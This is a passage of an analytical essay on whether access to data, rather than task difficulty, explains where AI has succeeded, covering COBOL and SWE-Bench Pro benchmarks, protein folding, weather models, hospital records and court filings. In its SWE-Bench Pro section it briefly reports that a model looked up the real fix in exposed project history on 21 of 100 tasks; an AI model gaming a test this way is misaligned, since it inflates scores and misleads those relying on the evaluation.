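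So Legacy-Bench fits the rival explanation, that models do best on checkable tasks, at least as well as it fits a shortage of data. COBOLEval helps to separate the two. Most of GPT-4o's programs failed to compile, an error that is easy to detect, which suggests the model hadn't seen enough COBOL. The 2026 agents' programs mostly compiled but contained mistakes that nothing flagged. Missing records may still play a part, since a programmer who had worked on payrolls for years might notice that $275 was an odd deduction.

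Tchourakov and colleagues also found that agents could rarely move a COBOL program into Java, Rust or C++, while they moved Fortran into C++ at a reasonable rate. Dau and colleagues measured the 84% for COBOL into Java on short exercises. Reading the language is only a small part of moving a real insurance system, where the code may be the only written record of the rules for a deductible and the output has to match what other systems expect, byte for byte.

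Newer models do better on some of this work. On Vals AI's *Code Migration*, GPT-6 Astra scores 67.7% and Claude Opus 5 scores 57.5%, but the test mixes COBOL-to-Java conversion with migrations between modern languages, so the figure for COBOL alone could be quite different. CodeSOTA's *COBOLBench* lists GPT-5.5 at 11% and four other models at 9%, even with four attempts per task. Scores range from 9% to 90% depending on the task tested, so no single figure describes how good AI is at COBOL.

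### Public and proprietary repositories

A second comparison uses modern programming languages throughout and varies who can see the code. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro from the histories of 41 software projects. A model gets a project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and succeeds if its change passes new tests without breaking the old ones. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the 1,865 tasks into 731 from 11 public projects, 276 from 18 private codebases bought from startups, and 858 from 12 other public projects that Scale keeps in reserve.

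Most of the large gap between public and private code in the first results probably came from the testing conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* also gives paired scores from 2025, in which the gaps are smaller. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on public tasks to 17.8% on private ones, and GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. The same site also lists a public score of 41.8% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. Some of Scale's runs stopped an agent after 50 steps and capped its costs, while others allowed 250 steps and any cost. Comparing GPT-5's 41.8% with its 14.9% would suggest a penalty of 27 points, but the paired scores show a penalty of 8.

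Scale's public board now has Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in the lead with 61.5%. For the private tasks, Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, recorded the scores on Scale's other board in September. Muse Spark 1.1 led there too, with 51.5%. Four models ran with the same agent software on both sets:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
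| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The average gap is about 10 points. The margin of error is around 6 points for each private score and 3 to 4 points for each public score, so the smallest gap could be due to chance. The other three are probably real, but that doesn't mean the privacy of the code caused them.

The main problem is that nobody matched the tasks. A startup's product and a large open-source project differ in size, age, documentation and purpose. Even within the public set, Scale Labs found projects where every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks and others where some models solved more than half. With 11 projects in one set and 18 in the other, a few hard codebases could produce a 10-point gap. The 858 reserve tasks would be a useful control, because they also come from public projects but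 nobody outside Scale has seen them. If models did as well on those as on the public tasks, familiarity with the published test could not be inflating the public scores, but Scale does not publish results for the reserve tasks.

The tests are also unreliable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others pass incomplete work. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The audit covered only the public tasks. If the share of tasks that no correct solution could pass were ten percentage points higher in the private set, a perfect programmer would score 10 points lower there than on the public set. Scale released a corrected public set of 642 tasks in September, but that doesn't show how many private tasks are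 faulty.

Errors can also inflate scores. Morph describes a March 2026 report that the test environments included each project's full history, so an agent could look up the real fix. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers of the agent software closed the loophole within a week, but Scale hasn't disclosed which version produced its scores.

These leaderboards also lag behind the best models. Anthropic reports 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 5.5, using its own agent software, but Scale lists no score for that model on either set. OpenAI reports that the best public score rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. At that pace, even a real penalty of 10 points might mean only a short delay, although converting a score gap into months would require a more careful analysis.

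### Private questions in an open field

Even a perfectly matched comparison of this kind would test something narrower than the institutional explanation. A startup's code is private, but software is an open field, and AI developers have trained models on a vast amount of public Python and TypeScript that does similar things. The private tasks therefore mostly show how well a model handles an unfamiliar project. In a closed field, the model's training data includes little work of that kind from anyone.

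Two recent studies suggest that keeping the questions private makes little difference by itself. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents 820 reasoning problems that need only everyday knowledge. One shows a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead, although the United States introduced ZIP codes in 1963, and asks where the meeting described in the letter took place. The same pool of authors wrote all the problems before the researchers designated 615 as public and 205 as private. Across 47 combinations of model and settings, scores on the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model showed a systematic advantage on the public part.

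All 820 problems were still private when Patel and colleagues tested the models, so the result can't show what happens after publication. It is a baseline for how two sets of questions compare when they come from the same source and differ only in their label, and the two halves of SWE-Bench Pro look very different from that baseline.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, compared public questions with newly written ones. Decision models take a text and a list of options, such as the departments that might handle a complaint, and give each option a probability. Bodner created four private datasets that no model could have trained on, most of them modelled on public ones. They cover commands to a kitchen assistant, a catalogue of invented software tools, clauses from Scottish leases, and support tickets at a fictional research laboratory. Only one model was significantly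 more accurate on the public data, by 4.7 points.

Language models wrote Bodner's private examples, and Bodner dropped any that had no majority answer among the models. The private sets may therefore be easier than real records. One model got 99.8% of the lease clauses right without help. An easier private set could hide an advantage the models had from seeing the public data.

Bodner's invented tools more closely reflect what makes a closed field difficult. When the tools had opaque made-up names, adding a one-line description of each raised accuracy by 17 to 40 points, depending on the model. When the names were clear, descriptions added almost nothing. The models could do the sorting once a sentence of context told them what the local names meant. Access to descriptions at the time of use would therefore be enough to remedy this kind of ignorance, provided somebody has written them.

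Strong results on public benchmarks don't always carry over to real company records. Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026) work at SAP, whose software runs accounts, purchasing and supply chains for large firms. In *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*, they tested seven methods on public benchmarks and on 557 prediction tasks assembled from internal business tables. The rankings differed, and TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, two of the strongest models on public tables, did worse on the business tasks than an untuned random forest, a method from 2001 that averages many simple decision trees.

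The business tables differ from public ones in ways that could explain this. They contain more text and codes and fewer plain numbers, their columns are more repetitive, and their patterns change over time. An item number such as 1000023 might refer to a turbine at one customer and a cardboard box at another. ConTextTab, a model designed to use the text in tables, did well on the business tables. Schambach also helped develop that model. The team kept only tasks on which some baseline method already worked reasonably well, which may have favoured methods similar to the baseline.

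A lack of training data may not be the main cause here. TabPFN and TabICL learn largely from artificial tables, so public benchmarks matter mostly as targets that researchers improve their designs against. Kim, Schambach and colleagues make this point about availability themselves. Outside researchers could measure progress on public tables every day but had no way to measure it on SAP's. On this reading, SAP shaped what the models became good at by withholding evaluation access, and a firm could correct much of that by letting outsiders run tests, without releasing any records for training.

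### Protein structures

If access to data matters more than difficulty, AI should have mastered some problems early, even though people had struggled with them for decades, because the data was open. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are the two best examples. Both are famous successes, so they can't show how often open data leads to success. Seismologists have also shared earthquake recordings for decades, without comparable success at predicting when a large earthquake will strike.

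A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take a laboratory months or years, and for about half a century scientists tried to predict it from the sequence of amino acids alone. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a model from Google's DeepMind, came close to solving this problem for single proteins. At that year's CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet released, the median error in its predicted protein backbones was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

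AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that opened in 1971 with seven protein structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. The archive's managers estimate that an average structure would cost about $100,000 to replace, so recreating the whole archive would cost around $17 billion.

In the 1980s many crystallographers published papers about protein structures but withheld the atomic coordinates, since rivals could use them. After a campaign within the field, the International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines for depositing the data in 1989, and journals and funders increasingly made deposit a condition. Authors could at first delay release for up to a year, but in the late 1990s leading journals began to require it on publication. Of these cases, this one most clearly supports the claim that institutions, rather than the difficulty of the work, decide what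 developers can train on, because the experiments were just as hard after the rules changed. Drug companies, which don't have to publish, still keep many structures private.

The open archive of protein structures doesn't explain why AlphaFold succeeded when it did. DeepMind entered an earlier version at CASP in 2018, when most of the same structures were already available. On the hardest group of proteins, AlphaFold's typical score rose from roughly 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. The archive grew only modestly in between, so most of the improvement came from a new design and the effort behind it. Open data made the result possible, but someone still had to find a method that could use it.

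The problem also had features that few professions share. Each protein has, to a good approximation, one correct structure, and a computer can score a prediction against it in seconds. CASP had given the field regular blind tests since 1994. Huge public databases of protein sequences provided further clues, because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. DeepMind reported that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. The company also had the model predict structures for about 350,000 sequences whose shape nobody had measured, then added the confident predictions to its training data.

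Comparing proteins with RNA, which also folds, gives a rough check on how much the archive contributed. The Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures, and at CASP in 2022 the best RNA predictions came from groups that used older methods and human expertise instead of deep learning. RNA is also more flexible and has fewer useful related sequences on record, so the shortage of structures is only one likely reason deep learning did worse there.

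### Weather

Most of the leading AI weather models train on ERA5, according to *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). ERA5 is a reconstruction of the world's weather for every hour since 1940, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, produces it for the European Union's Copernicus programme. The archive holds several petabytes of data, and anyone, including companies, may use it free of charge.

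National weather services supplied many of the observations. They had long exchanged data because no country can forecast its own weather without measurements from its neighbours, a motive to share that banks and hospitals mostly lack. When some services began to sell data, the World Meteorological Organization adopted a resolution in 1995 that committed its members to share essential observations without charge or restriction.

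In 2023 DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a weather model trained on 39 years of ERA5 data, beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, each combining a quantity such as temperature or wind with a height and a number of days ahead. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, whereas the physics-based system needs a supercomputer. ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025.

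As with proteins, much besides openness helped. The atmosphere follows the same physical laws everywhere, so a model can learn from every point on the globe, and every forecast can be scored within days. To build ERA5, ECMWF runs a modern physics-based model over the past and corrects it with the observations available for each hour, which fills in every place and time where nobody measured anything. The training data therefore draws on decades of human work on forecasting. Hospitals have no comparable model to fill in the missing parts of their charts. Models such as GraphCast also start each forecast from a fresh analysis of the present weather, made the same way as ERA5, so they need access to current data as well as the archive.

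Filling these gaps also causes problems. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that ERA5 is less reliable where observations are sparse, and that its rainfall figures come from the physics model instead of direct measurements. Researchers have found errors in its temperatures for the Ethiopian highlands, and drying trends in parts of the Amazon that don't appear in observations. A model trained on ERA5 learns these errors too. Training also usually aims to reduce the model's average error over the whole globe, which Mozaffari and colleagues argue favours well-observed regions.

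Forecasts are less accurate in poorer countries, where weather data is sparser. One study found that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries are more accurate than one-day forecasts in poor ones. This gap predates AI, but AIFS hasn't removed it. AIFS improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecast most in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Sparse data may not explain the whole gap, because poorer countries are more often tropical and tropical weather behaves differently.

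This is still useful evidence that the amount of data affects skill, because the model, the task and the archive are the same in every region. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a large part of the problem is that poorer countries have too few weather stations, although some countries also restrict their weather data.

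## Hospitals and medical records

Hospitals record what doctors saw, ordered and decided, and often what happened to the patient afterwards. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2024), in *Health Data Platforms*, put the output at exabytes a year (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). These records already exist, whereas poorer countries lack weather data largely because nobody took the measurements. A developer who wants to train on medical records has to start by asking whoever controls them for access.

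### Who controls a patient's record

Usually no single institution controls all of a patient's medical data. In the United States, the hospital keeps the chart, the insurer keeps the claims, and an outside laboratory or pharmacy may keep its own files. Patients have a legal right to a copy of their records, but this doesn't let them decide what the hospital does with the originals.

Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each general practice in England is the legal controller of its patients' records. The doctors who own the practice decide what to share and are legally responsible for it, and their software suppliers must follow their instructions. NHS England, which runs the country's National Health Service, controls several national datasets. A Health Bill proposed in May 2026 would add a single record for every patient, and Ali fears this would move control from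 clinicians to politicians.

Software suppliers can have more influence than their legal role suggests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that some contracts make hospitals pay a high fee per image to retrieve their own scans. Epic Systems is the dominant software supplier to large US hospital groups. *Redesign Health Study* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 71% of health systems had an "Epic-first" policy for buying AI, based on a survey of 112 executives. Redesign Health, which ran the survey, founds start-ups that sell to the same hospitals, so it has a reason to draw attention to Epic's position.

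### One request for training access

A developer might ask an American hospital for patients' discharge summaries, their scans and their outcomes over the following year. *Data Privacy and AI Progress*, published in The Regulatory Review, lists three common routes under HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law: the patients can authorise the use, a review board can waive that requirement, or the hospital can de-identify the records by removing details that identify people. Asking a million former patients individually is hardly practical, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't, so large projects tend to rely on de-identification.

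HIPAA allows two methods of de-identifying medical records. The hospital can delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and most locations smaller than a state, or an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The second method suits AI training better, because deleting dates damages data meant to show the order of events. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) used the second method. Its data came from TriNetX, a company that gives researchers access to records of about 75 million patients. Because an expert had certified the data, the study didn't need patients' consent.

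Records of diagnoses, procedures, medicines and laboratory values are easier to anonymise than discharge summaries, where a doctor might mention that the patient is the mayor's sister, a detail that no list of identifiers covers. Health records also leak. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) cites a March 2026 Guardian report that confidential records from UK Biobank, a research collection on half a million volunteers, had appeared online. A hospital that shares its records takes on some of this risk, often for little in return.

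The hospital's ethics board then reviews the project. Boards are used to approving a particular study with a stated question, and a general-purpose model fits that process badly because nobody can list everything it will do. After that, lawyers have to settle who may see the data, who owns the resulting model and whether it may leave the hospital.

Extracting usable data from medical records can take a long time. For a project on heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed patients' electrocardiograms, which the hospital had stored only as PDF images. They had to write software to turn the images back into numbers. The project took more than eight years, although they accept some of the blame.

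The same kind of work can start almost at once inside an established platform. Epic pools de-identified records from its customers in a database called Cosmos. *Emory teams turn health data into research at EPIC Cosmos Datathon* (Emory News, 2026) describes clinicians and data scientists using such data for research projects over two days. These projects were presumably much less ambitious, but the teams also didn't have to find, clean and merge the records first.

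### The case for health data platforms

Mullainathan and Obermeyer use their heart attack project to argue that the lack of accessible data is the biggest barrier to medical AI. Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for blocked heart arteries. The test is invasive and expensive, so it's worth doing only if a blockage is fairly likely. The researchers trained a model on one large hospital's records to predict whether a test would find a blockage, then compared its predictions with the doctors' choices.

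On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which is reasonable by American standards, but many of the tests were wasteful. The hospital would have cut 62% of its tests if it had stopped testing wherever the predicted cost exceeded $150,000 per year of life gained. Doctors also missed patients who needed a test. They tested only 38.3% of patients in the riskiest tenth, and among the highest-risk patients they left untested, 15.6% had a serious heart problem within 30 days. Testing rates happened to vary between shifts, and the highest-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die.

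The paper then argues that the usual explanations don't fully account for why hospitals use so little AI. Financial incentives can't be the main one, because a hospital that earns a fee per procedure would profit from testing more high-risk patients, and one with a fixed budget would save money by testing fewer low-risk patients. Regulation isn't decisive either, since the US Food and Drug Administration has approved hundreds of AI and software devices. The paper also reports that doctors were eager to use a tool once somebody showed them that it worked.

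The remaining factor is access to data. Both researchers taught at the same university, but only the one on the hospital's payroll could see its records. Every analyst they wanted had to become a hospital employee. The researchers don't think privacy fully explains such rules, given the technical protections available. They think the rules persist because everyone would gain from shared data, but no single hospital would gain enough to do the work of sharing it.

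Both authors hold substantial stakes in Dandelion Health, a company that prepares hospital data for AI developers, so the conclusion favours their business. The argument is also weaker than it may seem, because the hundreds of approved devices that suggest regulation isn't decisive also show that developers found enough data to build them. The heart attack model already existed when the paper appeared, but it still needed a large randomised trial before hospitals could be expected to rely on it.

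The case is stronger as evidence about which records matter. The model could correct doctors because it learned from test results and what happened to patients over the next month, and no textbook contains those links. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also expect more from scans and heart traces than from written charts. Doctors write the charts, so they have probably used most of what is in them, whereas a scan may contain signs that nobody has noticed.

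### What is open and what is closed

Developers can get most of medicine's published material, including case reports, though publishers charge for some of it. The best-known collection of hospital records that outsiders can use is MIMIC, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped create with data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version covers critical care patients from 2001 to 2012. The fourth adds later years and emergency patients, and has more than 300,000 discharge summaries. MIMIC is free to researchers who complete a course on research ethics and sign an agreement.

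The agreement limits the data to scientific research and forbids passing it to third parties, so a company can't simply add MIMIC to a chatbot's training data. But researchers rely heavily on MIMIC. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating care, used a version of it, as did *EveryQuery* (2026), a prediction model, and *Foresight* (2022), a model of patients' timelines. One Boston hospital that chose to share its records therefore strongly influences what medical AI research measures.

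MIMIC covers very sick patients for the days or weeks they spent in one hospital, and contains hardly anything about their earlier years of general practice care or their recovery at home. Long patient histories, scans linked to outcomes, and community care records remain mostly closed. Some of this data will never become available because hospitals delete or overwrite old files to save space.

### Exams, published cases and real charts

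Models now do so well on medical exams that the exams are of little use for measuring their ability. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview answered about 96% of a standard set of US licensing questions correctly; the pass mark is roughly 60%. Published cases are harder. In 2025 Microsoft turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the solver has to ask for each detail and order each test. OpenAI's o3 found the diagnosis in 79% of them, and in 86% when Microsoft's software coordinated its questions. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, and the journal picks cases because they are unusual.

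Early results on real charts were much worse. In 2024 researchers led from the Technical University of Munich gave models the MIMIC records of 2,400 patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. On a subset that hospital doctors also diagnosed, the doctors were right 89% of the time and the best model 73%. The models did worse when they had to decide which tests to order. All of them were based on Llama 2 and were well behind the best models even then. The researchers used open models partly because MIMIC's terms ruled out sending records to services such as ChatGPT. The hospital's conditions therefore affected which models the researchers could evaluate, as well as what developers could train on.

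A stronger general model later reversed the result. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel gave OpenAI's o1 the chart information available at triage for fewer than 80 real emergency patients. Reviewers who didn't know which answers came from the model judged that it gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases, while two senior doctors did so in about half. The sample is small and the task differs from the Munich one, but both studies used patients from the same hospital. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, but nothing suggests that o1's performance came from buying hospital charts.

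Diagnosis might be the part of medicine where private records matter least, because textbooks explain which symptoms go with which diseases. In 2025, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, tested tasks that depend more on what happens later. They used 668,331 of the hospital's notes to predict whether patients would return or die within 30 days, whether they would stay a long time, what other illnesses they had, and whether their insurer would refuse to pay.

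The researchers scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 50%. Without extra training, general and medical language models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks, and did well only on the fifth, predicting deaths. The researchers then trained their own model, Lang1, on the hospital's notes mixed with web text, and fine-tuned it on past patients whose outcomes they knew. With one billion parameters, Lang1 beat models up to 671 times its size that had no extra training.

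All the models could read the same notes, so the difference can't be due to a lack of access at the time of use. This is probably the clearest evidence that missing training data limits general models in hospitals. Whether a patient returns depends partly on how that hospital discharges people and what care is available nearby, and whether an insurer pays depends on its usual practices. A patient's chart contains little of this information.

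The same experiment shows that a developer may not need the whole archive. When the researchers also fine-tuned general models on the known outcomes, Lang1's lead shrank to between 3.6% and 6.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from a modest set of notes with outcomes attached, and the billions of words of other hospital notes added less. NYU Langone built both the test and the winning model. Today's general models are also stronger than the ones it tested, so the gap may have narrowed.

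Hospitals are already fixing the failures that occur only because a model lacks access to the patient's chart. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a Stanford system that prepares cases for meetings of cancer specialists. The researchers ran models on the records of 1,180 patients through Microsoft and Google services that kept the data inside Stanford's protected systems. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to use an Epic tool that draws on patients' records during office visits.

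### Models trained on patient histories

Some data holders have trained models themselves or let researchers do it under their supervision. Three such projects treat a patient's history as a sentence, with diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays in place of words, and train a model to predict the next event. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, which Epic built on Cosmos with Microsoft and Yale. In September 2025, a European team published Delphi-2M, which was trained on UK Biobank. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a national version of Foresight by researchers at University College London and King's College London.

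| | Comet | Delphi-2M | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 118 million | about 400,000 | about 57 million |
| Data | 115 billion events, 2012 to 2025 | dated diagnoses across more than 1,000 diseases, plus a few facts such as smoking | over 10 billion events, 2018 to 2023 |
| Basis for use | de-identified records that hospitals pooled | volunteers' consent | de-identified records under Covid-19 rules |
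| Results | matched or beat specialised models on most of 78 tasks | average AUROC of about 0.76, or 0.67 in Denmark | none released |
| Status | in development at Epic | research model | paused since June 2025 |

Comet makes a prediction by simulating a patient's future many times and counting how often an event occurs. If a stroke happens in 3 of 100 simulated futures, the predicted risk is 3%. Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models they had trained separately for each task on the same records. The largest Comet model beat those models on most outcomes for patients starting a new diabetes drug, and on half of the outcomes for high blood pressure. It did worse than them on every diagnosis task for high cholesterol, and the team doesn't know why. Larger versions of Comet consistently did better than smaller ones.

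Comet began with no knowledge of language or medicine, so its skill comes entirely from the records. But the comparison doesn't show how a leading general model would do if it could read the same histories, or if Epic fine-tuned it on them. Even 118 million patients didn't provide much data for this purpose. The full dataset comes to 151 billion tokens and the largest model trained on 1.7 trillion, so it must have gone through the records about 11 times.

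Epic makes Cosmos and the tools built on it available only to health systems that contribute data. This gives hospitals a strong reason to join, and outside developers can't buy access. *Epic Systems wants to use AI to predict future health* (Chaffee, 2026) reports that Epic was still pursuing prediction from patient records in August. If Epic's models turn out to be much better than general ones, most AI companies would be unable to offer medical prediction of the same quality.

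Delphi-2M was trained on roughly 300 times fewer patients than Comet. For many diseases it predicted about as well as existing single-disease risk scores, though a standard blood test was better at predicting diabetes. When its developers applied it unchanged to 1.9 million Danes, its accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. Some drop was to be expected, because the UK Biobank volunteers it was trained on are healthier than average and joined between the ages of 40 and 69, and the two countries record illness differently. A copy trained entirely on artificial histories generated by Delphi-2M did only slightly worse than the original. Artificial histories can apparently pass on what a model has learned without releasing anyone's record, but generating them still requires a model trained on real records.

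### Why Foresight stopped

NHS England let Foresight's researchers work only inside its Secure Data Environment, a protected computer system that neither the records nor the trained model could leave. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but could not see the records or the model. The records included hospital admissions, vaccinations, diagnoses and medicines, but not clinicians' notes, blood tests or scans, and NHS England calls the data "broad but shallow". The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre arranged the access, noted in May 2025 that the project also had to stay within research related to Covid-19.

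That restriction led to the dispute. General practices had supplied patient data for Covid research during the pandemic. In June 2025 the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) complained that nobody had told them the data was being used to train an AI model. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, their joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. The RCGP (2025) said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

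The dispute over Foresight was more about purpose than individual consent. The doctors objected that the data came with a promise about its use, and that using it for a model that predicts heart attacks and hospital stays might break that promise. No patient had agreed to Foresight, but patients don't individually agree to most research on de-identified NHS records.

Foresight's researchers published a preprint about the project in August 2026. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by medConfidential, a privacy campaign group very hostile to the project's leaders, quotes the preprint as stating that the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full data, and run first evaluations. They had not yet asked to export any results when the pause began, so nobody outside can check how well Foresight works. medConfidential contrasts this with NHS England's assertion that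 the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits". It also reports that the Information Commissioner found NHS England, not the research institute Health Data Research UK, legally responsible for the data. The project was still on hold when medConfidential wrote.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) raises the more general objection that a large model may retain patients' details in a form nobody can inspect. It argues that researchers should therefore be able to take out findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug, but never the model. Under such a rule, a general chatbot could not learn from NHS records, however carefully they were de-identified.

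Foresight is strong evidence that institutions can stop a model for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. The data existed, the computers were available, and the training had largely succeeded technically. It can't show how much skill was lost, because the results still haven't been released.

In November 2025 the government planned to relax the rule on pandemic data by opening the records to "consented research", according to a Digital Health report that Mediformatica reposted. This would help projects such as UK Biobank, whose participants signed up, but not projects like Foresight that cover the whole population.

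Patients can also opt out of sharing their data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports about 60,000 additional opt-outs from NHS data sharing in four months, which the minister blamed on distrust of Palantir, the American company that runs an NHS data platform. That is about 0.1% of the people in Foresight's data, far too few to affect a model's accuracy unless they are concentrated in particular groups. The political effect could be larger, because a health service that fears more opt-outs may refuse data requests it would otherwise approve. Plans to get around such refusals include the European Health Data Space, a European Union scheme for reusing health records, and federated learning, which trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own data.

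### General models in clinics and patients' own copies

General models have become useful to doctors without any of these archives. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to add a checking tool based on GPT-4o to its record system. The tool read what the clinician entered and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample from 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards.

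Penda changed the software and coached its staff to use it, but it did not need to train the model on its patients' records. This is evidence against the institutional explanation for routine primary care, where published guidelines cover much of the work, such as prescribing. It is weaker evidence about the predictions that NYU Langone tested, such as whether a particular patient will return to hospital, because a clinician can't look up the answer in a guideline.

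Patients have also begun to share their medical records with AI models themselves. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people in the US connect their records, and Anthropic announced a similar feature for Claude the same month. The law entitles patients to a copy of their records, so neither company needs the hospital to agree to an AI project. The model can read test results and medication lists from several providers, which sometimes gives it more information than any one doctor has.

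Better records may not remove the main difficulty for patients. In an Oxford experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, language models given a written medical scenario identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public using the same models identified one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people using their usual methods. Participants often left out important details or didn't follow good suggestions. A connected record would supply a prescription that the patient forgot, but not a symptom that they never mention.

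OpenAI says it does not train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, so for now these connections give the models access to records only during a conversation. Patients could also authorise training. If a few million did, a developer would have long medical histories spanning hospitals, clinics and insurers, which hardly any American data holder can assemble alone. However, the volunteers would probably differ from other patients.

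## Courts and legal records

Courts, unlike hospitals, publish much of their work. Judges explain their decisions in writing so that later judges and lawyers can follow them, and open proceedings let the public keep watch on the courts. But most disputes end before a judge writes anything, and lawyers keep their advice confidential, so much legal work leaves no public record. If institutional control of data shapes what AI masters first, models should be better at finding and applying legal rules than at pricing a settlement, planning a trial or negotiating.

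### Which legal records are public

Suppose a warehouse worker sues an employer for unpaid overtime. The overtime statute and the appellate opinions on which workers it covers are public. Anyone can usually get the worker's complaint and the employer's reply from the court, often for a fee. The worker's lawyer writes a memo estimating what the claim is worth, which only the lawyer and the client will ever see. The two sides then settle for a sum they agree to keep confidential.

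| Record | Access in the United States | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and appellate opinions | mostly public | publishers own the summaries and indexes |
| Federal trial filings | public | page fees |
| State trial filings | public in principle | separate systems, paper files, few bulk downloads |
| Settlements and arbitration | mostly private | contracts between the parties |
| Sealed cases | closed | court orders, and laws that protect children and others |
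| Lawyers' drafts and advice | closed | privilege and the duty of confidentiality |

The public part of the legal record is a skewed sample of disputes. Only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the two sides tend to settle when they agree on the likely result, so the cases that reach judgment are disproportionately uncertain. A model trained only on judgments therefore has few examples of the clear-cut cases that lawyers spend much of their time settling.

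Lawyers' own files are the hardest to obtain. Privilege belongs to the client, and showing a privileged memo to an outsider can forfeit it. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from it, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A firm with thousands of clients would have to ask each one. Removing names may not help much, because the facts of a large deal often identify the client.

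### What a million federal filings cost

PACER, the online records system of the US federal courts, charges $0.10 a page, up to $3 per document, so a filing of 30 pages costs as much as one of 300. Opinions are free, and transcripts have no cap. A million filings can therefore cost at most $3 million, and a plausible mix costs much less:

| Type of filing | Number | Pages each | Price each | Total |
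|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short orders and notices | 600,000 | 3 | $0.30 | $180,000 |
| Motions and briefs | 300,000 | 15 | $1.50 | $450,000 |
| Long exhibits | 100,000 | 80 | $3.00 | $300,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | | $930,000 |

Finding the filings costs extra, because PACER also charges up to $3 for a docket sheet, the list of everything filed in a case. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) draws on 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 cases, or about eight per case. At that rate, a million filings would come from about 123,000 cases, whose docket sheets would cost up to $369,000.

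The price will rise to $0.12 a page on January 1, 2027, for five years. PACER's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026) explains that the money will help pay for a new filing and access system, but doesn't mention the cap. If the cap stays at 30 pages, it will rise to $3.60, and the filings in the example will cost about $1.12 million. Gabe Roth of Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for more open federal courts, calls the increase price gouging. In the group's *Price Gouging Meets Chutzpah* (2026), he says the real cost of retrieving a filing is closer to a tiny fraction of a penny per page.

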